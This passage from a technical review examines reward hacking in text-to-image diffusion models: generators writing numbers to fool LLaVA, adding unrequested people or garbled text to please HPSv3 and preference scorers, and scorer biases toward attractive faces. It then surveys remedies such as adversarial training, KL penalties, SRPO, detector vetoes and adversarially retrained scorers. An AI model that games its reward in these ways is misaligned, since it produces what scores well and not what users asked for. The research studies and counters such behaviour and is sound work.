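DDPO, the policy-gradient method used as a baseline for DRaFT and AlignProp, also relies only on scores. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced it and tested it with a reward based on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA describes the picture, and a text-comparison measure scores how well the description covers the prompt.

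Black (2023), in a blog post also titled *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, reports that when prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator drew text loosely resembling the number, which fooled LLaVA. People can see the text, so it isn't a hidden pattern, but it fails the small-dose test because no amount of lettering adds an animal to the picture. CLIP has the same weakness, which is why Fort and Whitaker had to subtract a penalty for lettering. Stable Diffusion presumably learned to write the number because it already drew letters now and then, and DDPO training made the images that scored well more common.

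Another change in the LLaVA experiments is harder to classify. As training went on, pictures matched prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" much better, but nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like. Black and colleagues offer two explanations. Pictures of animals doing human activities are probably more often cartoons than photographs in the generator's original training data, so the cartoon style may be the easiest way to draw the scene. Or LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily, which is the only one of the two explanations that would involve a weakness in the judge.

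The same visible change can also be a success under one reward and a failure under another. When Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for small JPEG files, it removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained, which is a sensible way to shrink a file. A background left bare because scenery doesn't raise an object detector's score is a defect if the user wanted a complete picture. Black and colleagues report that with too much training, the generator eventually destroyed all meaningful content, whether the reward was file size or a learned score.

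With the LAION predictor as the reward, DDPO turned photographic animals into minimalist black-and-white line drawings. The aesthetic reward in this run had a bug that DDPO's developers later fixed, so the drawings may not reflect what the predictor scores highly, and a working version might have produced something else.

### Newer scorers, similar habits

Generators trained on HPSv3, which succeeds HPSv2 and uses a larger vision-language model, still learn to add things that nobody requested. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo et al., 2026) trained a generator on HPSv3 with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that creates several images for each prompt and makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. After 500 steps, the generator added a person to its image for a prompt about a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. The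 paper observes that standard scorers often put too much weight on bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centered on people.

Some of these habits depend on the network inside the scorer. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, built a scorer out of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and trained it on the same mixture of human choices as HPSv3. It was slightly more accurate on choices held out from training, at 77.6% against 76.9% on the newest benchmark. They then used each scorer to train a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO, and had GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rate the images every 60 steps:

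| Generator | Average GPT-5 rating | Average Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Trained on DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

The DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and kept rising after the outside ratings had peaked. Visible hacking appeared at about step 1,020 in both runs, even though training included a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Faces and objects turned toward the viewer and became rigid, and the images gained more and more invented details. The HPSv3 run also exaggerated color and contrast. The DiT-Reward run preserved shapes better but tended toward muted colors and added faces that didn't belong. Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to the scorers' architectures and earlier training, since both scorers were trained on the same people's choices.

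More preference data doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a scorer on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare the output of competing models. They used it to train two strong generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, with a reinforcement learning method that also uses only scores. In comparisons judged by Gemini, the best version of FLUX.2-dev trained on preference alone beat the original 50.7% of the time, practically a tie. The figure for Ideogram-4 was 26.6%, even with an additional reward for legible text.

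Rewarding a generator for including requested objects can also teach it to add extra ones. In an earlier training method that Ban and colleagues reproduced, a language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model checks the picture against it. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained generator also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that such extra objects make the requested ideas easier for the vision-language model to recognize. Similarly, in Hong and colleagues' study, training on the object detector led to simple scenes centered on objects.

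After adding further checks, Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best model and found two recurring kinds of hacking. In one, the generator replaced a requested style, such as the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, with cinematic photorealism, which many people like. In the other, it added unrequested, garbled text, such as strings of letters on a napkin. The text may earn a higher score because appealing pictures of posters and packaging often contain writing, but that explanation is untested.

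### Whose taste the LAION predictor encodes

What a scorer rewards depends partly on who rated its training images. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION predictor on about 330,000 images of art and reconstructed its development from public documents. They looked especially at images scoring 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality.

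Realistic cityscapes, landscapes and portraits did best. In a collection of mostly Western paintings, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, reached the threshold. Only one of 762 works by Picasso did, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 177 reached it, including 60 Japanese woodblock prints but nothing from the museum's Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman departments. Some of that gap may reflect the medium rather than the culture, because the predictor gives low scores to photographs of three-dimensional objects and those departments hold many such objects.

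The contest photographs in the predictor's training data came from an English-language site and averaged about 210 ratings each. Contest voters judged how well a photograph fitted a theme such as "skyscapes", but the predictor's training treated their votes as absolute measures of beauty. Only 294 AI enthusiasts rated the generated images and only 18 rated the logos, and the typical image in those two sets had one rating. Schuhmann gave the three sets equal weight because he liked the results of that weighting best.

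Images whose captions mention women were also more likely to pass the threshold than those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. Such biases can reach generators through filtered training data, as with the first Stable Diffusion. However, Taylor and colleagues note that recent developers disclose too little to show how much the LAION datasets still influence generators.

Scorers trained on preferences between images also favor a narrow range of images. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) tested HPSv3 on photographs whose motion blur or grain appeared deliberate. HPSv3 scored them much lower than clean generated pictures of the same content, even when the prompt asked for the blur or grain.

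### Attractive faces

Scorers can also accurately reproduce a bias in the human choices. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real ones, participants tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive, even when asked about image quality, and the effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

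Mannering and colleagues then edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, and measured how each edit changed the scores. Of the 40, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and another preference scorer. ImageReward was less affected, perhaps because its annotators' instructions focused on prompt match and fidelity. CLIP and the LAION predictor didn't show the pattern. Since several of the preference scorers started from CLIP, the bias probably came from the preference data.

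Their optimization experiments used the scorer's gradient, unlike the reinforcement learning cases. Generators fine-tuned with AlignProp and DRaFT produced increasingly attractive faces. For ReNO, the gradient search over starting noise, they used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and HPSv2.1 as the scorer. With the PixArt-α generator, 20 steps raised predicted attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the search produced nearly the opposite of what the prompt described.

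*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used ReNO, and found that it changed who appeared in the pictures and how they were dressed. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. When the prompt didn't mention race, optimizing for HPS or ImageReward led a classifier to label more than 80% of images of Black people as White.

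These changes are easy to see, and some may match what raters would choose in a quick comparison. Whether they count as exploitation depends on the aim. A scorer that favors attractive faces may be accurate if the aim is to predict raters' choices. But if the aim is to give users what they ask for, those choices are a flawed measure, and a scorer that predicted them more accurately would have the same flaw.

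An audit can also mistake a quirk of generated images for a social preference. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026), changing only the lightness of skin in generated faces made the LAION predictor appear to favor darker skin strongly. On real faces, the effect reversed and was 6.5 times smaller. The unaltered photograph usually scored near the top, and both lighter and darker versions scored lower. Changing the lightness of the rest of the picture had a similar effect, so the lower scores were mostly due to the editing itself. Xu notes that shifting skin lightness is not the same as changing a person's apparent race, so this result doesn't contradict the findings of Abdel Magid and colleagues.

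### How much of the AI look comes from scorers

Leaderboards based on people's choices can push generators toward the same look that scorers reward. Mannering and colleagues simulated one from their participants' rankings and found that attractive AI-generated faces beat less attractive real photographs by about 124 Elo points. When the real faces were more attractive, the real faces led by only about 12. A developer could climb such a leaderboard by making faces prettier without otherwise improving the images.

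But scorers aren't the only possible source of the look. The cartoon style in the DDPO experiments may have come from the generator's original training data, and *Position* observes that even deliberately unattractive AI images tend to keep a "polished AI look". To measure how much scorers contribute, a developer would have to train otherwise identical generators with and without aesthetic filtering and preference training, then ask people to compare the results.

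## Robust scorers and limits on the search

A developer can reduce exploitation by changing the scorer, restricting which images the search can reach, or limiting how far the search moves. Feature visualization uses image priors to restrict the reachable images. A diffusion model already keeps the search near plausible images, so most of the newer remedies change the scorer or limit the distance.

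### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training lowers a classifier's average loss on the training images as they are. *Adversarial training* lowers it on the worst version of each image within a small distance:

min_ψ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} ℓ(ψ; x + δ, y) ],

where ψ stands for the classifier's weights, y for the correct label, ℓ for the loss and ρ for the largest change allowed. Each training step begins with an attack, which takes several gradient steps on the image to raise the loss. The weights then move so that the classifier labels the altered image correctly.

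The linear case shows why this changes the gradient. Suppose a two-way classifier computes w·x and the label y is 1 or −1. The loss falls as the margin y(w·x) grows. The worst change of length ρ lowers the margin by ρ‖w‖, so adversarial training works with

y(w·x) − ρ‖w‖.

As before, w = v + e, where v is the true aim and e is an error that barely affects the scores of ordinary images. Ordinary training barely penalizes e, but adversarial training penalizes it because e makes w longer and so lowers the worst-case margin on every image. As e shrinks, the gradient turns toward v.

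Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, make a related argument for deep networks, citing a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its training loss and accuracy stay the same. For example, adding a ripple to the classifier's output that is zero at every training image does not change the training loss, however steep the ripple is at those images. An attack would follow the ripple to a higher loss, so adversarial training tends to flatten it.

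That explains why meaningless slopes disappear, but not why the remaining ones look like fur or feathers. Kawar and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Tsipras and others that raising a robust classifier's probability for a class adds features that people associate with that class. *MAGIC* (2022) cites a conjecture that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the set of natural images. This remains unproven for robust classifiers, though Guo and colleagues proved something similar for gradients that pass through an ideal denoiser.

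### Pictures from one robust classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar et al. (2019) made images without a trained generator. For each dataset, they trained one robust classifier only for classification, then maximized its class scores by taking gradient steps on the image. The same procedure generated new images, filled in missing regions, turned one kind of object into another and sharpened low-resolution pictures.

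This remedy changes only the scorer, unlike an image prior. The optimizer still has full gradient access and searches over images directly.

### Robust guidance compared with ordinary guidance

Kawar and colleagues tested whether a robust classifier also guides a diffusion model better. They trained one on noisy ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. For each picture, the attack took up to seven gradient steps and could change the picture by a length of at most 0.5. It stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong label, because a full attack on a very noisy picture could overwhelm the classifier early in training. The robust classifier then guided Dhariwal and Nichol's label-trained generator, with their noise-trained classifier as the comparison. Each classifier ran at its own best guidance scale:

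| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Ordinary guidance improved FID by 2.94, and the robust classifier improved it by only a further 0.12. FID is itself computed with an ImageNet classifier, so Kawar and colleagues also ran a survey. They generated 200 pairs of images, each pair sharing a label and random seed, and asked people which image was more realistic and better matched the label. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier's image, 32.4% favored the ordinary one's, and the rest expressed no preference. Most people who expressed a preference chose the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary one's in 31.5%.

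The advantage is real but moderate. The robust classifier's gradient could carry more information about the class, so the advantage doesn't show that ordinary guidance had been fooling its classifier.

Kawar and colleagues argue that a robust classifier's gradients can't be considered adversarial to metrics such as FID, because people can recognize features of the class in them. But the classifier's training covers only tiny changes to an image. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over all 49,152 color values, is about 0.002 per value, less than one brightness level. Guidance moves an image much farther, and the training doesn't guarantee that the gradient stays meaningful over that distance.

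### What robustness costs and what it leaves

A seven-step attack can add as many as seven forward and backward passes to each training step. Robustness can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. *MAGIC* therefore uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small limit on the perturbation so that it stays accurate. In the guidance experiment, the robust classifier reduced variety, with recall falling from 0.59 to 0.56. In a few cases, the ordinary classifier also gave better lighting, color saturation or focus.

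A robust scorer can still reward a visible feature too much. The earlier linear scorer of color saturation is already robust, because small changes to an image barely affect its score, but that score keeps rising past the point where people want more color. Adversarial training removes errors where the score changes sharply over a short distance, but it doesn't correct a score that rises gradually in the wrong direction over a long distance.

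### Flattening a preference scorer

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, consider an equally robust preference scorer impractical because it would need a more expressive network and a great deal of labeled data. When training their scorer on Arena votes, Ban and colleagues took the less demanding step of randomly varying the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images and adding noise. When they trained a generator on that scorer alone, the score still kept rising after quality had begun to fall. The experiments on handwritten digits showed that random changes are much weaker than deliberately chosen ones.

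Kim and Sim leave the scorer's weights alone and change where they compute its gradient. They replace the reward r(x) with the lowest reward within a distance ρ, which they approximate as

r(x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖).

Each training step generates an image, moves it slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, and uses the gradient at that point to update the generator. It also moves the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward before computing the update. Moving the image can help only where the gradient changes over short distances. If the reward were exactly linear in the pixels, the gradient would be the same at both points and the move would have no effect.

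To test whether steep drops in the reward cause trouble, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured how much a small step could lower the reward. The larger this drop, the lower the images scored on PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). But they took these measurements over the course of training, so the correlations could arise partly because the drop and the scores both change as the generator drifts.

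Training with the flattened reward raised the score that it optimized as well as the scores that it didn't:

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1, flattened | ImageReward | ImageReward, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.57 | – | −0.069 | – |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 0.126 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 0.032 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 0.794 | 0.903 |

The flattened runs reached higher rewards, so they didn't do better merely by changing the generator less. The large gain with AlignProp is weaker evidence than it seems, because plain AlignProp barely improved its own reward in this setup. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 human raters but describe it as too small for firm conclusions.

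### Charging for distance

Reward damping, MIRA and LoRA scaling all limit the distance moved. The most common limit in reinforcement learning is a *KL penalty*, which changes the goal to

E[r] − β KL(q ‖ p),

where p is the original generator's distribution and q the trained one's. When both generators add noise of standard deviation σ at a denoising step, the divergence for that step is

‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²),

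where μ and μ₀ are the average next images that the trained and original generators predict. Adding this up over all the steps gives a limit on how far the finished images can have moved.

The best distribution for this goal is the reward-tilted one with λ = 1/β. Raising β from 1 to 2 therefore cuts the effect of a 3-point scoring error on an image's relative probability from a factor of about 20 to about 4.5. The effect of a real 3-point improvement shrinks by the same amount, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether the score is accurate. In the ideal case, changing β only moves the result along a single path of distributions.

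*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, May 2026) reported results consistent with this. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at similar rewards, images from runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking. This comparison was qualitative, so it doesn't rule out smaller differences at equal reward. Preference rewards led to recurring styles, colors and templates. Rewards for verifiable properties, such as whether the requested objects appear, usually did more damage, including missing backgrounds and repeated structures.

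A large enough penalty prevents hacking by blocking most of the optimization. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO. PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82 without a penalty but only to 21.84 with one, an eighth of the gain. When the reward was the accuracy of lettering in the image, the penalized run kept two thirds of the gain. Mao and colleagues found the penalty's strength hard to set, because a weak penalty failed to stop the hacking and a strong one blocked improvement.

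The kind of limit can still matter. SERF, which ties each training target to the original generator, kept more variety than DRaFT-LV at the same PickScore. Liang and colleagues' finding is about the usual KL penalty and may not hold for other ways of staying close to the original generator.

### Scoring the difference between two descriptions

*Semantic Relative Preference Optimization* (SRPO) changes the reward so that some of the scorer's biases cancel. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, score each image against two versions of its prompt, one with a wanted quality added and one with an unwanted quality. The two additions might be "Realistic photo" and "CG Render". For a scorer built like CLIP, the reward is

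r(x) = f(x)·(C₁ − C₂),

where f(x) is the image's vector and C₁ and C₂ are the vectors of the two texts. Suppose a scorer adds a bonus b(x) for reddish color, whatever the text says. The bonus appears in both scores and drops out of the difference. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 does favor reddish tones, while PickScore favors purple and ImageReward favors overexposure.

Much of the reward for matching the prompt should cancel too, because both texts describe the same scene. But if a scorer associates red with realism, that bias remains in the difference.

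SRPO also changes which denoising steps the reward can train. This part of the method, which Shen and colleagues call Direct-Align, adds known noise to a finished image, has the generator predict a small part of that noise, and removes the rest exactly. The result is clear enough to score even when the noised image was almost entirely noise, so training can reach the early steps that set the overall structure. In a test on 200 prompts, training only on the last quarter of the noise levels led to noticeably more reward hacking than training only on the first quarter.

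They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 and had trained annotators rate images for 500 prompts. The last two columns give the share of ratings at the highest of four levels:

| Method | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Realism "excellent" | Overall "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
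| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align alone | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

SRPO did not change the HPSv2.1 score, yet people rated its images far higher than the original generator's. The methods that raised the score, including DanceGRPO, which uses only scores, did no better overall than the original generator. Direct-Align alone didn't help either, so the gain depends on the relative reward, which acts on the scorer.

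Part of this success comes from aiming for realism, on which FLUX.1-dev had scored poorly. But on 200 photographic prompts, the SRPO version beat FLUX.1-dev even when FLUX.1-dev's prompts included words about realism.

The method works only for qualities that the scorer recognizes. "Painting", the most frequent word in HPSv2's training prompts, gave the best results, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artifacts. For aesthetic scorers that take no text, Shen and colleagues instead compared each image with a slightly noisy copy of itself. Sample pictures suggest that this also reduces reward hacking.

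### Several scorers at once

Averaging scorers helps more when their errors differ more. Suppose each of four linear scorers is the sum of the true aim v and an error perpendicular to v and equal to it in length. Half of the gain from optimizing against one scorer then comes from its error. Averaging the four cuts that share to a fifth if their errors are perpendicular to each other, but only to 38% if half of each error's squared length comes from a component that all four share. Scorers built on CLIP probably share some error.

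Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone produced the right objects against bare backgrounds. Adding HPSv2.1 restored richer scenes and delayed reward hacking, but it still appeared with enough training, so they recommend stopping early even with combined rewards. Hong and colleagues also found that combining rewards solved only part of the problem, and they added ArtifactReward to cover flaws that the other scorers missed. Combining rewards can also lower individual scores. When Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its GenEval score reached 0.98 with GenEval as the only reward and 0.92 with CLIP and HPSv2.1 added.

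Shen and colleagues object that blending scorers only balances opposite biases. For example, CLIP's bias toward dark pictures can offset HPSv2.1's bias toward saturated ones, but the result is a compromise between the two rather than a reward free of both.

### A separate target for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that reward hacking arises because training uses one target for every prompt, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. The usual loss subtracts the reward from a constant, but that constant has no effect on the gradient. It would be better to say that the loss has no stopping point, so training keeps pushing for higher rewards even on prompts where the generator has little left to gain.

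Their method supplies stopping points:

1. Generate 50 images for each prompt and score them with several scorers.
2. Keep the *Pareto frontier*, the images that no other image equals or beats on every score while beating it on at least one.
3. During training, find new images that fall short of the frontier, and use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match two sets of points, to pair them with points on it.
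4. Use the scorers' gradients to reduce the distance between the paired scores.

At this stage the targets are combinations of scores that the original generator has already reached, which limits the distance moved. GPT-4o also checks at regular intervals for early signs of hacking, removes the responsible scorer if it is a weak one, and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Its judgments matched those of human experts in 90.5% of 200 test cases. Once only strong scorers remain, the frontier can advance with the generator's best new images.

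Ba and colleagues classed two of their four scorers, ICT and HP, as strong because they predicted human choices about 88% of the time. After Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo was trained with their method, 48.0% of images improved on both strong scorers, compared with 36.2% for the best alternative. Only 17.1% improved on all four. Ten annotators preferred the method's images to the original generator's 76% of the time and to those from a weighted blend of all four scorers 80% of the time. They preferred the method's images to those from training on HP alone 61% of the time, so a good choice of scorer accounts for part of the gain.

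### Rewards that can only be taken away

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues built a reward from a preference score and two checklists for each prompt. The first checks whether the requested content appears, and the second checks whether the image contains things the user wouldn't want. They used the second only when the user seemed to want strict adherence to the prompt. When they used it for every prompt, it replaced harmless background detail with plain white.

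They then added detectors for the two kinds of hacking they had found in their own generator, garbled text and drift toward photorealism. A detector could work as one more reward, but then the generator might learn to please the detector. They use it as a veto instead. If z is an image's preference score relative to the batch average, and a detector finds a violation, the score becomes

z − max(z, 0).

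A z of 1.5 drops to 0 and a z of −0.5 stays at −0.5, so an image gets no reward for avoiding the violation. With the Arena scorer, the veto version beat the original FLUX.2-dev in 63.5% of comparisons judged by Gemini, while the version that added the detectors as a reward won 52.6%.

| Reward | Wins, judged by Gemini | Wins, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Content checklist alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
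| Preference and content checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, with the checklist for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The vetoes changed which comparisons the generator won but didn't raise its overall win rate. It won more comparisons for clean text and accurate content and fewer for composition and style, which is why averaging the weights of the two generators helped.

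Human votes on Arena confirm the improvement. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 Elo points, a lead over the original that corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram-4, trained without vetoes but with an extra reward for legible text, rose from 1,204 to 1,224, and the new rating has a margin of error of about 13 points.

Collecting more comparisons, like all these remedies, changes the scorer. Increasing the preference scorer's training data from 10,000 comparisons to 5.6 million raised the generator's win rate from 53.7% to 64.2%. Ban and colleagues still saved each run at five points and kept the best version, which limits how far the optimization goes. Their detectors cover only the kinds of hacking that someone had already noticed.

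### Retraining the scorer against the generator

Mao and colleagues update the scorer while the generator trains, much as a GAN does. Their method, Adv-GRPO, needs a set of good reference images, and they generated eight per prompt with Qwen-Image, another image generator. When the trained generator's images score higher on average than the references, they take this as a sign of hacking. They then retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image network to minimize

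−E[log R(x_ref)] − E[log(1 − R(x_gen))],

which raises the score R of the reference images and lowers that of the generated ones. The remedy acts on the scorer, and it keeps acting as the generator changes.

This is one of the clearest comparisons at nearly equal reward. Ordinary Flow-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.82 and Adv-GRPO reached 22.78, but human evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's images for quality 70% of the time. Adv-GRPO did not eliminate PickScore's biases, however. Its images won 72.6% of aesthetic comparisons against the original generator's, but lost some image quality.

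A scorer retrained on images that fooled it can also learn the wrong features. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained an ImageNet classifier on fooling images, it apparently learned to detect the style of the pattern generator. A scorer that compares Qwen-Image's pictures with another generator's could likewise learn to recognize Qwen-Image.

Mao and colleagues used a similar effect by replacing PickScore with DINOv2, a network that learned general visual features, and training a small classifier on top of it to separate reference images from generated ones. With anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime. With the Qwen-Image references, evaluators preferred its pictures to the original generator's 72.4% of the time on aesthetics, and GenEval rose from 0.61 to 0.69. The pictures also won more than 70% of comparisons on aesthetics and quality against those from a generator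 fine-tuned directly on the references, so direct imitation doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the training rewards resemblance to the references, so it doesn't push the generator to correct their flaws.

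## Does gradient access make exploitation worse?

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) hypothesized in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning because they have direct access to the scorer's gradient. Most remedies change the scorer or limit the search, but if this hypothesis is right, developers might do better to avoid methods that use the scorer's gradient, even when they are faster.

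The argument against gradients combines several claims:

1. A gradient raises the score faster than scores alone do.
2. At the same score, a gradient leaves a worse image.
3. A gradient leads to errors that other searches would not find.
4. Withholding the gradient would protect the scorer.

Reaching a given score faster does no harm by itself, because the developer can also stop sooner. Whether gradients make exploitation worse depends on how images from gradient-based and gradient-free search compare at the same score, and on which of the model's errors each method finds.

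### The Pinterest comparison

Zhang, Tzeng and their colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with five methods, all using ImageReward as the scorer and 1.5 million training prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users. Only two of the methods, ReFL and DRaFT, used the scorer's gradient. The team's own method is policy-gradient training similar to DDPO. Reward weighting trains on images generated by the original model, giving more weight to those with high scores. RAFT repeatedly generates images with the current model and trains on the best one in every 24.

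| Method | Scorer's gradient | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic score | Training hours | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – | – |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 6.9 | 4 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 8.4 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 12.1 | 1 |
| Reward weighting | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 33.8 | 2 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5.5, then diverged | 5 |

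The scores are for DiffusionDB prompts, and the ranks come from human comparisons on 400 prompts, 300 of them from DiffusionDB. Each comparison paired an image from the reinforcement learning run with one from another method, so the order of the other four methods is inferred from how each did against that run.

ReFL is the best evidence for the hypothesis. It had by far the highest ImageReward score, but its pictures contained too much detail and high-frequency noise, and people ranked them fourth. The raters' instructions drew on those given to ImageReward's annotators, which should have helped a generator with such a high ImageReward score. But ReFL also raised the score much more than the other methods did, and the published ranking doesn't show how its images would have compared if training had stopped at a score of 0.845.

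DRaFT and reinforcement learning ended with nearly equal scores, and people preferred the reinforcement learning images. This comparison comes close to testing the second claim, but the two runs differed in other ways. The reinforcement learning objective included a *pretraining loss*, which kept training the generator on ordinary denoising of captioned images, while DRaFT's did not. DRaFT also trained on 3 images per processor at a time instead of 16, because backpropagating through the generator takes so much memory. The team reimplemented all the competing methods, so the results may partly reflect how well each one was tuned.

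The pretraining loss could account for much of the difference. When Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues removed it from their own method, the pictures became grainy and less realistic, although the method still had no access to the scorer's gradient. The loss may also have affected the aesthetic scores, because the captioned images it used had all scored above 6 on the LAION predictor. The four methods that trained on these images all ended with a higher aesthetic score than the original generator, while DRaFT, the only method that didn't train on them, ended with a lower one.

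ReFL included the pretraining loss, so leaving that loss out can't explain ReFL's noise. But the overall ranking doesn't follow gradient access. RAFT, which doesn't use a gradient, came last. Reward weighting came second with about half of DRaFT's ImageReward score, perhaps because it trained only on the original generator's images and so stayed close to them. Training DRaFT, the top method, on ImageReward alone had the side effect of making skin tones in its images less balanced, raising a measure of imbalance from 0.567 to 0.659.

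### How much faster the score rises

The first claim has good support, since both DRaFT and AlignProp reached high scores many times faster than DDPO. A survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), concludes that methods using the reward gradient are clearly faster and often reach higher rewards.

DRaFT was also faster than reinforcement learning in the Pinterest results, though by much less than in the earlier comparisons. It finished in about 70% of the time and used roughly 1.5 million images, compared with 2 million for reinforcement learning. DRaFT took about 4,000 steps to converge and reinforcement learning took about 1,000, but each DRaFT step used 384 images (3 on each of 128 processors), while each reinforcement learning step used 2,048.

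A score-only method called PRDP allows another rough comparison. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, generate two images a and b for the same prompt and train the generator until

log[q(a)/p(a)] − log[q(b)/p(b)] = [s(a) − s(b)]/β,

where p is the probability that the original generator gives to the denoising run that made an image, q is the trained generator's probability for the same run, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The reward-tilted distribution satisfies this equation for every pair, so PRDP can aim for it without the scorer's gradient.

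Using 512,000 scored images, PRDP raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's average HPSv2 score on four kinds of unseen prompts from 0.270 to 0.318. DRaFT-LV started from almost the same score and reached 0.354. DDPO became unstable when trained on a large set of prompts, and its score fell to 0.247. PRDP's KL penalty holds its score down, so DRaFT-LV's higher score isn't due to its gradient access alone.

Score-only methods sometimes outperform methods that use the scorer's gradient. Dai and colleagues found that VARD, a score-only method, reached higher scores than ReFL and DRaFT-1 on the LAION predictor, PickScore and ImageReward, with substantially fewer training images. VARD's added network can guide every denoising step, while the other two methods use the scorer's gradient at only one. However, Dai and colleagues ran DRaFT-1 on all the generator's weights instead of small added matrices, so DRaFT-1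 may not have performed at its best.

A gradient usually speeds up training, but how much depends on the scorer, on how much of the generation process the gradient covers, and on how well each method is tuned.

### Images at equal scores

The second claim is false in the linear case if both searches use the same space. Let a generator turn random starting noise z into an image x = Az, and let the score be w·x. A gradient step on z that raises the score by g changes the image by

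g AAᵀw / ‖Aᵀw‖².

Best-of-n uses no gradient. When it picks an image that scores g above the mean, though, that image differs from the mean image, on average, by the same amount and in the same direction as an image optimized by gradient to the same score. Both methods therefore get the same share of their gain from the scorer's errors. Best-of-n also adds random differences that don't affect the score.

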